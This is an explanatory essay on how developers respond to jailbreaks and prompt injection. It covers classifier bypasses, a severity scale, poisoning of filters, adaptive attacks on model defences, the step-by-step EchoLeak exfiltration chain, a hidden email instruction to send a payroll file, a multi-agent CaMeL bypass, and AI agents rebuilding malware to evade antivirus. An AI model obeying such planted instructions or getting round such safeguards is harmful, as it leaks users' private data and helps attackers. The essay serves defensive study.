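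On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the public, and its classifiers were meant to block dangerous hacking. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on this problem. It had also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous.

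Researchers at Amazon got past the classifiers with prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the government imposed export controls on both models on Friday 12 June. The controls required Anthropic to block foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

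Anthropic then gave the same tasks to less capable models. Models including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weakest. Anthropic concluded that the Amazon researchers had obtained only routine defensive work, which its classifiers block as a precaution.

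Anthropic nevertheless worked with the government to train a new classifier against the technique. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts more ordinary programming work. Government testers examined both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extremely strong. On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

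So a developer under heavy pressure closed a known gap in less than three weeks, but it is less clear that this made anyone safer. The 99% figure applies to one technique, and when the classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just found could identify the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker lost almost nothing. But the company had an obvious interest in making the original bypass look minor, and if its tests are wrong, the bypass was more serious than it says.

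Researchers found the bypass through testing, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone had used it in an attack. A government that feared abuse pressed for action on their findings, so the case shows that fear of abuse can be a strong motive before any abuse has occurred.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

Anthropic and the US government had no agreed way to describe how severe the Amazon finding was. Days before the controls ended, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, called for the government to collect reports of jailbreaks in one place, assess how severe each one is and respond accordingly. Anthropic then proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

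The draft from Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools can do the same | It speeds up experts considerably |
| Breadth | How many different tasks or targets it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many types of attack |
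| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn it into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain it | It took months of specialist work and remains confidential | It is already public |

The total determines a level from 0 to 4: informational, low, medium, high or critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the result but not lower it. They might raise it if, for example, a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer can't fix the problem quickly.

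Capability gain is scored first, because a score of zero ends the assessment at level 0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would count as informational today, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell.

Under that rule, the Amazon bypass would probably also get the lowest rating, informational, since weaker models could do everything Fable 5 did. That rating may well be right, but the company that drafted the scale is the one whose model the government had just restricted, which is a good reason for somebody other than the developer to do the scoring, as CNAS recommended.

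The levels are supposed to determine how a developer responds. So far, Anthropic has announced a specific response only for the most severe level. It would begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it had confirmed the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. It is also setting up a team to watch the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock. But its announcement sets no deadline for the less severe levels, so a researcher who reports a "high" jailbreak doesn't know when to expect a fix. CERT's old rule at least gave software vendors a date, 45 days after the report.

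On the discoverability axis, a jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can score zero, and it gets the full score once it is public. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but it means a researcher who stays quiet may wait longer for the repair, much as software vendors were slower to patch flaws that only they had heard about.

### Poisoned feedback

A filter that learns from attacks gets part of its training data from attackers, who can choose what to send. The best-known failure of this kind is Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users corrupted in 2016. Microsoft had tested Tay and prepared for many types of abuse, but Peter Lee, a vice-president at the company, later wrote that it had made a critical oversight about the specific attack that a coordinated group of users carried out.

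A jailbreak filter is better protected than Tay was, because the developer labels the attacks as attacks instead of treating them as examples to follow. But *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated that correct labels are not enough to protect a filter. It studied SpamBayes, a free program that learned from its users' email which words were typical of spam.

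In their main attack, the attacker sends spam stuffed with ordinary words. The user correctly marks it as spam, and the filter learns to associate those words with spam. The filter then starts sending legitimate messages to the spam folder, until the user can no longer rely on it and may well turn it off. The attacker needed to control only 1% of the training messages. In a narrower version, the attacker uses words likely to appear in one future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, so that the victim will not see it.

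Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that measured whether training on a message made the filter worse at sorting known email and, if so, kept the message out of the training data. This stopped the broad attack but not the narrow one, because a message aimed at a single future email does not noticeably worsen the filter's performance on old ones.

Filters for language models have the same problem. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that pipelines which retrain jailbreak filters on observed attacks are vulnerable to poisoning. Before installing a new classifier, developers can have people review the new examples, trace where the examples came from, and compare the classifier with the old one on a broad range of harmless requests. These checks take time, and the jailbreak that prompted the repair still works until the developer finishes them.

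## Whether a fix holds against the next attack

The researchers who tested retrained filters used new attacks, but nobody had designed those attacks to beat the retrained versions. When a method stops working, criminals look for another. The most direct measurement of what happens then comes from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players rob each other's bank accounts by fooling a language model. In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed all 563,349 attacks in the game's database, which covers June 2023 to February 2024.

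### A game of robbing banks

Each player owns a virtual account guarded by a language model. The player writes instructions telling the model to reply "access granted" only when someone enters a secret code. An attacker who doesn't know the code submits some other text, and the game places it between the victim's opening and closing instructions. If the model's entire reply is "access granted", the attacker takes 5% or 10% of the balance. About 8% of the attacks on other players succeeded.

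Victims can look up every attack on their account, including its full text and the model's reply. They are better informed than most AI developers, who miss some attacks and often can't tell whether the ones they see did any harm.

Chen and colleagues counted 12,531 breaches, and the owner changed the defence within a week after only 21% of them, usually by rewriting the instructions. After 73% of breaches, the owner didn't return to the game within that week. When the owner did return, they changed the defence after 78% of breaches.

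Some of those players would have changed their defences anyway, because keen players revise them often. Players changed their defences within a day after 17% of all breaches. But the chance of a change was only 3.3 percentage points higher after a breach than after a failed attack on the same player. This suggests most of the quick changes were not a response to the breach.

The changes helped. The team grouped closely related attack texts into families and tracked the family behind each breach. A family might become less successful for reasons unrelated to the victim's repair, so the team also measured its success against other players over the same period. In the 203 cases with enough attacks to compare, the success rate fell by 24.5 percentage points more against the victim than against the others. The margin of error is wide, putting the difference between about 13 and 36 points.

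In a similar set of 218 cases, attacks from the family succeeded against the victim 54% of the time before the repair and 24% afterwards. Against other players, the rate went from 30% to 28%. The difference arises because the victims had been unusually vulnerable to that family, and the repair made them about as vulnerable as everyone else.

The benefit also depended on how closely later attacks resembled the original. Chen and colleagues measured resemblance by the share of five-character strings two texts have in common, and repeated the comparison with stricter and looser definitions of a family.

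| Later attacks that count | Extra fall in success against the victim |
|---|---|
| The same text | 47.4 points |
| Similarity of at least 0.8 | 37.8 points |
| Similarity of at least 0.6 (the main definition) | 24.5 points |
| Similarity of at least 0.5 | 16.5 points |

Each row rests on a somewhat different set of cases, so the direction matters more than the exact figures. Even the main definition is narrow. A research assistant compared pairs of texts from the same family and judged that every pair read as edited copies of each other, and that 98% of pairs used the same technique. The 24.5 points therefore measure protection against near copies and don't cover attackers who switched to a different trick after the repair.

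### Victims who copy the attack

Players could also use the attacks they had read to rob someone else. To measure this, the team compared each attack a player received with up to five texts that others had sent to similar accounts in the previous 24 hours but that the player never received. Within a week, players reused 10.0% of the attacks that had succeeded against them, compared with 0.03% of the matched texts. They reused 0.7% of the attacks that had failed.

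Copied attacks worked unusually well because players mostly copied the ones that had just succeeded. Copied texts, meaning those an attacker had received before first using them, made up 9% of the attacks in this part of the study but 23% of the successful hijacks. Players who were already attacking others did almost all the copying. Of the 3,244 players who attacked anyone, only six began with a text they had received.

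A breach could therefore make one account safer while putting many others at risk. Chen and colleagues suggest that services that show customers the attacks used against them could describe the technique without quoting the text, or withhold the text until the customer has changed the defence. They haven't tested either idea, and customers may repair their defences less thoroughly without seeing the text.

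It is hard to know how much of this carries over to commercial AI. The game used language models from 2023 and virtual money, and players could do little more than rewrite a few sentences or choose among three models. A company can retrain a filter on a thousand variants of an attack, which should protect it better against reworded copies. Its fix also covers every customer at once, whereas a player who repaired an account protected only that account. On the other hand, players could see when an attack had succeeded, while a company looking for fraud in millions of chats has no such signal.

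The copying probably carries over best, since a jailbreak is also text that anyone can paste. How well repairs hold up against someone who studies them matters more for their durability, and researchers have been testing that for over a decade.

### Image classifiers and Go programs

An image classifier is a program that labels what a picture shows. Around 2013, researchers found that changes too faint for a person to notice could make a classifier label a picture of a school bus as an ostrich. They called such altered pictures adversarial examples. Finding one takes a fairly simple calculation. The attacker works out which small change to each pixel would most increase the classifier's error, makes those changes, and repeats until the classifier gives the wrong label.

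Researchers proposed many defences, and other researchers kept breaking them. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting altered pictures. The next year, they and Anish Athalye examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted, and broke six completely and one partly. Seven of the nine made it harder to calculate which pixels to change but did not make the classifier much less sensitive to those changes, so an attacker who found another way to do the calculation could still fool it. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, even though the designers had tried to test each one against attacks tailored to it.

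One approach did better. According to Nasr and colleagues, who compare this history with today's defences for language models, training on a fixed stock of altered pictures fails quickly once attackers adapt. Training gives meaningful protection only if the developer computes fresh attacks against the classifier throughout. In symbols, the developer looks for the parameters θ that minimise

average over pictures of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y), taken over all δ in S ]

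where x is a picture, y is its correct label, δ is the attacker's change, S is the set of changes he is allowed to make, and L measures how wrong the classifier is. The inner maximum is the worst attack on the classifier as it currently stands, so the training attacks change as the classifier improves.

The protection covers only the changes in S. A classifier trained against faint changes to pixels may still fail when somebody rotates the picture or puts a sticker on the object. A researcher can at least define S exactly for pictures, but nobody can list all the ways to ask a chatbot for something forbidden. Training on attacks collected from criminals is also closer to training on the fixed stock than to the method that worked, because the collection contains only attacks that somebody has already tried.

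Attacks can succeed even in the board game Go, which should be much easier to defend. Its rules are exact, and the best programs play far better than any person. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a leading free program, at settings where KataGo was superhuman. The opponent was poor at ordinary Go, but it won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly treated as safe, and then capturing the ring.

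KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that repair and two others. One repeated the cycle of attack and retraining over many rounds, and the other replaced the program's neural network with a different design. Newly trained opponents beat all the repaired programs, including those that resisted the old attack. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring trick.

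This weakens the case for learning from abuse, because the defenders had almost every advantage that a chatbot developer lacks. They knew exactly what the attack was, could generate as many examples as their computing power allowed, and could always tell who had won. They still fixed particular positions without fixing the underlying misjudgement about rings, much as software vendors have blocked one route to a flaw and left the flaw in place. But the attackers also had an advantage, because they could practise against a copy of KataGo for as long as they liked without being banned.

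### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues gave attackers similar freedom when they tested twelve defences for language models, and the attacks broke most of them. Each attack ran in a loop in which a program proposed some prompts, scored how close each came to success, and used the best to propose better ones. In one version, a language model wrote the prompts and the team retrained it on the scores. In another, a language model altered the most successful prompts to produce new ones.

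| Type of defence | How often adaptive attacks succeeded |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions that steer the model away from harmful or hidden requests | 95% or more against all three |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% against all three |
| A separate detector that screens text | 71% against one, over 90% against three |
| A hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Up to 95% against one, and every time against the other |

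The top row covers the kind of repair most Tensor Trust players made, which was to rewrite their instructions. This protected them fairly well against copies of an old attack, but a persistent search for new attacks gets around instructions nearly every time.

The defences in the second row come closest to learning from past abuse, because their designers generated attacks and trained the models to resist them. The attack success rate against one of them, MetaSecAlign, was 2% on a standard set of attacks and 96% under the adaptive search. In most attempts on these defences, the successful prompts imitated the format of the system operator's instructions. The training had taught the models to resist particular examples but had not reliably taught them whose instructions to follow.

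Keeping the design of a defense secret helped a little. MELON, one of the hidden checks, runs the model a second time on a dummy task and compares what it does in the two runs. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without any information about how it worked, and 95% of the time when the team simulated an attacker who knew the design.

The conditions favoured the attackers. In the tests on detectors, for example, the automated search received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which few companies would show a customer. But a developer can't rely on attackers lacking information if there are enough of them. The team also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand, with limited information and feedback. On a selected group of tasks, at least one person found a successful attack for every task, while the automated search succeeded on 69%.

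### The rising price of a jailbreak

Defences that eventually fail can still differ greatly in how much work they take to beat. The best-known sign of progress comes from two UK AI Security Institute tests on biological misuse, in which an expert needed about 40 times as long to jailbreak the later system as the earlier one. The institute expects a novice would have needed far longer.

That figure compares only two systems, and the institute hasn't named them. If they came from different companies, part of the gap may reflect how hard each company worked on safeguards rather than what the industry learned in six months. The institute also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, and that models answered some dangerous requests without any jailbreak.

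More capable models were not reliably harder to break in a public attack contest. Differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort a company puts into building and testing them. A company that neglects this work may sell a very capable model that is easy to abuse.

The same pattern continued in 2026, at a higher level of effort. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The UK institute still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the launch, some of them within hours. This comes from OpenAI's safety documentation, as reported by Penligent, a security software vendor. The jailbreaks worked throughout long hacking tasks and didn't seem to reduce the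 model's skill. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

Yet FAR.AI's July tests for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. FAR.AI's program split known jailbreak techniques into pieces and recombined them into several hundred thousand prompts, whereas the institute's testers were experts who could invent new ones. OpenAI had also blocked the jailbreaks those experts reported before FAR.AI began testing. So GPT-5.6 Sol may well be very hard to break by recombining known techniques and still take an expert only hours to break with a new one.

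In the same tests, an attacker could develop a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that worked across every type of harm for an estimated $58, or one for hacking alone for $24. Some of the jailbreak's components came from public forums, where anyone could find them in about 15 minutes. FAR.AI says that each weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack for which defences already exist. Every developer therefore had access to information about these attacks, but some had used it far more than others.

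### What a higher price buys

Whether a 40-fold increase in effort makes much difference depends on who is attacking and how fast the developer responds. Suppose an attacker needs A days to find a jailbreak, the developer needs D days to block it, and the attacker then starts looking for the next one. The share of the time in which he has a working jailbreak is

D / (A + D)

If the developer takes a week to block each jailbreak and the attacker takes ten minutes to find a new one, the attacker has a working jailbreak almost all the time. If he needs seven hours, about as long as the expert took in the institute's later test, he still has one 96% of the time. The developer would have to block each jailbreak within an hour to reduce that to an eighth of the time. An attacker who starts his next search while the current jailbreak still works may never be without one.

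So a persistent expert loses little from the extra effort unless repairs also become much faster. That effort matters more for everyone else. A fraudster with no special skill might copy a public jailbreak in ten minutes but wouldn't know how to invent one, even given a day. A longer search also involves more suspicious requests, which gives the developer more chances to ban the account before the attacker succeeds.

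Small failure rates also add up when an attacker can try repeatedly. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) compiled the prompt injection success rates that developers reported for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The rates fell slightly over time, but attackers who had ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. If the attempts were independent, each would need only about a 7% chance of success.

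Newer figures are much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect prompt injections the company's models resisted in an internal test rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, so the failure rate fell about 18-fold. If attempts are independent, an attacker needed about 18 tries for an even chance of at least one success before the improvement, and needs about 330 with the new model. That is a large gain for someone whose assistant reads a few suspicious emails a year, but a smaller one for a company whose agents read a million web pages a day, if attackers have planted instructions in many of them.

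The attempts aren't independent. A good attacker learns from each failure, so he may need far fewer than 330, but one who keeps sending variants of a method the model recognises may never succeed.

### Why old attacks fade

Published jailbreaks tend to work less well on newer models. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven published methods on four of Meta's Llama models and eight of OpenAI's GPT models. It counted an attack as successful only if the model gave a complete answer to the harmful question. Success rates generally fell from older to newer models, most clearly within the same series.

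Some of the methods had also never worked as well as their inventors believed. They reworded or split up the forbidden question so much that the model answered a different, harmless one, and earlier graders had counted its willing tone as a success. Small models sometimes resisted because they couldn't follow the jailbreak's complicated instructions. A low success rate can therefore mean that the model is robust, that the attack was poor, or that the model was too weak to understand it.

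The decline in success is evidence of improvement, because criminals reuse old jailbreaks. But it is weak evidence that models resist new ones, because developers have often had the chance to train a newer model on the published methods used to test it.

A model might learn to recognise the style of a jailbreak without getting better at recognising harm. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, found signs that this may happen. They gave eight open-weight models 264 test prompts, first in plain form and then wrapped in known jailbreaks. On average, the jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. But three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain prompts.

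One possible explanation is that those models refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, whatever the request. Maple and colleagues also consider three others: the models may really have been robust, they may have misunderstood the altered prompts, or the automatic graders may have made mistakes. If the first explanation is right, an attacker could get past these models by avoiding familiar tricks, and in some cases by asking directly. Testers could check that explanation by wrapping harmless questions in the same jailbreaks and seeing whether the models refuse those too.

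The choice of test prompts can also bias comparisons between old and new models. For one set of tests, OpenAI had automated attackers write prompts that would jailbreak its earlier models, then measured how often each model refused them. The earlier models did badly, which OpenAI says is expected because the attackers had chosen prompts that worked on them. In a separate announcement, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of jailbreaks for hacking, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI chose those prompts in a similar way, the gap would overstate how much harder Astra is to jailbreak for an attacker who develops new prompts against it.

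To reduce this problem, OpenAI had half of the fixed prompts written by an attacker model that had played no part in Astra's training. In another test, attackers could read Astra's answers and change their approach over several messages. These attackers had also played no part in training and were quite different from the ones that had. Astra did better than earlier models in this test too, which is more convincing than a high score on old prompts. The tests left out the classifiers that protect the finished product, so they measured the model alone.

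Much of the improvement in Astra's resistance to prompt injection came from training on attacks generated by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. This resembles the one method that worked for image classifiers, because the developer can keep generating new attacks instead of relying on a fixed collection. But it has the same limit, because training covers only the attacks that the automated attacker can generate. In February 2026 the UK institute (UK AISI) announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

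None of these gains is permanent for a model that people can download. Researchers have tried to make such models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on fewer than 100 examples brought it back. Old attacks also keep working on any copy that nobody updates.

### Attackers who repair their own tools

Attackers also learn from failure, and AI can help them learn faster. In September 2026, Anthropic described a hacking group that it calls GTG-20006 and links to Russian state espionage. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies and military drone makers, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It used Claude in nearly every part of its work, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

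Antivirus products often recognise malware by its signature, a pattern in the code that an analyst identified in an earlier attack. Once a spy's malware can be recognised, the spy has to write a new version, which used to take skilled people some time. The group GTG-20006 gave this job to AI agents, which checked whether security products were detecting its malware. When one did, the agents repeatedly changed, rebuilt and tested the code until the product no longer detected it. They then placed the new version on servers ready for the next attack. People in the group intervened mainly to adjust the agents' instructions.

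Some of the group's malware also blocked updates to the victim's security software. Even if an analyst identified the new version of the malware the same day, the fix might not reach the victim's computer.

Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, get around new detections faster than defenders can develop and release them. "In theory" is a reasonable qualification, because the company hasn't published how long each rebuild took or how often the new malware went undetected in real use. Defenders can automate their work too. But signatures are the narrowest kind of fix, since each one matches code that an analyst has already seen, and they are the first to lose value when malware becomes easy to rewrite. Evading a product that detects what malware does, such as copying every saved password from a browser, is harder than rearranging code.

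An attacker would find it harder to run the same loop against a commercial chatbot's safeguards than against antivirus software. He can install antivirus software on his own computer and test against it in private as often as he likes, just as researchers could practise against KataGo. To test a jailbreak on a hosted model, he has to send it to the developer, who can record the attempt, ban the account and train on the prompt. He can reduce that risk by practising on an open-weight model first, or by spreading his attempts over many stolen accounts. The developer's best chance of staying ahead of attackers is to notice their attempts while they are still failing.

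## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

A developer can ban a user who keeps trying jailbreaks, but someone who plants a prompt injection in an email may have no account to ban. The developer has to stop the model from following the planted instructions, or else limit the damage when it does.

### Why filters keep missing injections

Websites once had a similar problem with their databases. Many built each database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who typed part of a command into a search box could make the database run it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

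Language models have no such separation, because they read instructions and data as the same text. Developers can put markers around an incoming email and tell the model not to obey anything between them. Microsoft (2025) does this, and also runs a classifier trained on known types of injection. But the model still has to read the marked text to summarise it, and sometimes it follows an instruction it finds there. Microsoft calls such defences probabilistic, because they make an attack less likely to work but don't rule it out.

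Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily make it harder to hijack. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained copies of a small model on successful injections from two automated tools. One tool had found 7,132 and the other 4,282. In three of four such comparisons, the copy trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack with unfamiliar attacks. The tests were small, but the researchers' explanation is plausible. They think the larger collection was mostly rewordings of a few tricks. A developer who trained on thousands of real attacks could have the same trouble if criminals copy each other.

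Since some injections will always get through, the damage each one can do matters as much as how often they succeed. Suppose attackers hijack a customer service agent in one of every thousand conversations, and the agent can open 10,000 customer records. If the attackers take everything they can reach, the company loses an average of ten records per conversation. A filter that let through a tenth as many attacks would reduce that to one. If the agent could open only the record of the customer it was talking to, the company would lose an average of one record per thousand conversations, even without a better filter.

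Such a limit also works against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, because engineers can block an agent's access to the payroll without predicting the wording of an injection. Microsoft compares this approach to the protections that stop memory flaws from becoming usable exploits, such as the one it added to Windows XP in 2004.

### One malicious email

Suppose Ana runs a small firm and has an assistant that can read her inbox, open her documents, browse the web and send email. She asks it to summarise the day's messages. One appears to come from a supplier but contains a line, in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to find the latest payroll file and send it to an outside address. With no limits in place, a hijacked assistant opens the file, sends it and gives Ana a normal-looking summary.

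Developers can interfere with this by running the agent in a sandbox, an enclosed environment where the operating system controls which files the agent can open and which servers it can contact. They can also give the agent only the permissions its current task needs, which is called least privilege, or require the user to confirm risky actions. In Microsoft Outlook, for example, Copilot can draft an email but the user has to send it. The table shows what each limit would do for Ana on its own. The last row is a design called CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the agent's actions.

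| Limit | Does the payroll file get out? | What the attacker can still try |
|---|---|---|
| File sandbox that excludes Ana's documents | No | Have the assistant forward emails that mention salaries |
| Network sandbox that allows only her mail server | Yes, by email | Anything else that email makes possible |
| Least privilege, with read access to today's messages and nothing else | No | Put false information in the summary |
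| Confirmation before sending | Only if Ana approves | Make the email look routine |
| CaMeL | No, because the plan has no sending step | Put false information in the summary |

The network sandbox works poorly here because the assistant needs the mail server for its ordinary work. It would have stopped the assistant from uploading the file to the attacker's website, but *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an attacker can still use an injected prompt to send data out in a plausible email if the sandbox permits any email.

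File and network sandboxes also depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secret it can read, and an agent with unrestricted file access could change the system to escape the sandbox and reach the network.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) has a simpler rule for spotting dangerous combinations, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". Data theft becomes possible when a system has access to private data, reads text that an attacker may have written, and can send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. An email assistant has to read both private messages and messages from strangers, so its developer mostly has to restrict how it sends data out.

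### Separating the planner from the text

CaMeL (2025) builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models with different powers. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A planning model sees the user's request and a list of available tools, but never the contents of an email or web page. It writes a short program that sets out every step in advance. For Ana's request, the program would fetch today's messages, pass them to another model to summarise, and display the result.

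The other, quarantined model reads the supplier's message, including the hidden line. That line may well fool it, but the model has no tools, so it can only return text. The program stores that text without showing it to the planner and moves on to the next step. The email can't add a step that sends a file, because the planner finished writing the program before the quarantined model read the email.

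An attacker can still redirect information when the plan itself includes sending something. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to send the meeting notes to whoever Tom names in his latest message. If the attacker can tamper with that message, he can put in his own address, and the program will use it. CaMeL therefore keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks it against rules before any tool runs. A rule might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't authorised to read it. The protection depends on how well people write those rules.

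Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a way around the design in systems with several agents. They set up a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL, and asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. They had also planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider. The database agent and the coordinator both treated the database's contents as untrusted, and neither changed its plan. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated everything in the request as coming from its user, including the planted instruction, and emailed the applicants' details to the outsider.

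To address this, the team had agents pass instructions and untrusted data to each other separately. On a set of test tasks, attacks then succeeded 0.0% of the time, compared with 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL protection and 12.9% with none. The researchers found the gap by reasoning about where the original design's guarantee stopped, without needing a criminal to find it first. Someone who looked only at the 0.2% might have thought that design was good enough for groups of agents.

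### EchoLeak

Researchers were also the first to demonstrate a serious injection attack on a major office product. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search an employee's emails and files to answer questions. The startup Aim Security spent about three months studying how it worked, and in January 2025 reported to Microsoft that an outsider could steal data through it by sending a single email. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak.

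The attack had to get past four protections, which Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, go through in turn.

1. Microsoft's classifier looked for instructions aimed at Copilot, so the researchers worded the email as if they were asking the human recipient to do something.
2. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, it retrieved the email along with internal files. The hidden instructions told it to put the most sensitive details into a web address in its answer. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them.
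3. A link still needed someone to click on it. The researchers had Copilot present the address as the location of an image, which the employee's browser tried to load automatically.
4. The browser would load images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any other address on request, so it passed the data on to the attacker's server.

The classifier and the link filter failed because they recognised only particular patterns. The list of approved sites was a containment measure, and it failed because Microsoft had approved a site without considering everything that site could do.

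Microsoft tried a fix in April but found further problems in May (Goldman, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, 2025). It completed the repair before Aim published its findings on 11 June. A spokesperson thanked Aim for reporting the flaw before it affected customers, so by Microsoft's account the change came from research. Nobody has found evidence that criminals used the flaw.

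Five months is a long time to fix a flaw this serious. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, attributed the delay partly to the novelty of the problem, since it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. An attack in progress might have sped up the fix, but it would have exposed somebody's confidential files.

Parts of the repair were narrow. Reddy and Gujral mention that Microsoft began removing the unusual links and embedded images from incoming messages, which would stop this attack but perhaps not one that encoded its instructions differently. Microsoft also reportedly let customers keep Copilot from accessing outside emails in some situations. This limit is broader, but it makes the assistant less useful.

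Microsoft says that when someone reports a flaw, it looks for related ones too. It says a report from another outside researcher, Johann Rehberger, led it to block data theft through images altogether, and that it then blocked other routes, such as certain untrusted links. But the security company Checkmarx says Microsoft did not commit to fixing a similar leak in a related product, Copilot Chat, because it didn't consider the leak a vulnerability. Google's Gemini assistant avoids this type of leak by not displaying images from outside addresses.

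### Keys inside the test environment

Criminals carried out the next attack. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian-speaking group, which Anthropic calls GTG-50020, that had previously broken into hotel booking and financial technology companies. The group took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and hoped to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it.

The group then targeted an AI vendor, which Anthropic doesn't name, that ran an automated sandbox for evaluations. The group planted instructions in material the sandbox processed. This exposed the credentials the sandbox held, including the vendor's working API keys for several AI providers. The attackers used those keys in place of their own against the vendor and unrelated targets. They went on to try similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, with small adjustments for each.

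The group tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. Anthropic says the group never broke into the company's own systems.

Even a perfectly sealed sandbox can't protect a secret that the agent inside it can read and report. The obvious remedy is to keep passwords and other secrets outside the sandbox. Anthropic had already done this in October 2025 in the web version of its programming agent, Claude Code. The agent sends its requests to a separate program outside the sandbox, which checks them and adds the real password before passing them to the code-hosting service GitHub. The vendor could have used the same arrangement, so it's hard to argue that the industry needed this attack to discover the remedy. Anthropic doesn't describe what the vendor changed afterwards. The follow-up attacks also came so quickly that the other companies had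 little time to learn from the first victim.

The evidence that attacks led to changes is better for METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models. In March 2026, an attacker found a researcher's agents running on a personal server whose login check had failed. He asked one agent for its API key, got it, and used about $600,000 in credits over three weeks. In May, hackers who appeared to want access to advanced models probed METR's public systems for some time.

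METR (2026) regarded both incidents as near misses and spent more on security because of them. It added spending alerts to keys where it could, and began reviewing applications before researchers put them online. It now runs its public services separately from its internal systems, so that a mistake in a public service can't expose internal data. It also reduced permissions and made credentials expire sooner.

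The attack clearly gave METR a motive to improve its security, but it taught METR little about security in general, because network isolation and minimal permissions were already among its stated principles. The attackers exposed places where METR hadn't applied those principles, but they missed the most serious weakness, a bug in a public viewer for test transcripts that could have revealed unpublished data. They briefly checked that part of the system without finding the bug. An independent researcher later found it and received a bounty.

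### Why the products changed

Several AI products acquired stricter limits in 2025 and 2026, and their developers have mostly explained why. At launch, Claude Code required users to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, reports that users approved about 93% of these requests and were paying less attention to them within weeks. In October 2025, the company introduced a sandbox that cut the number of requests by 84%. It cited users tiring of the requests and the risk of prompt injection as its reasons, and didn't mention an attack.

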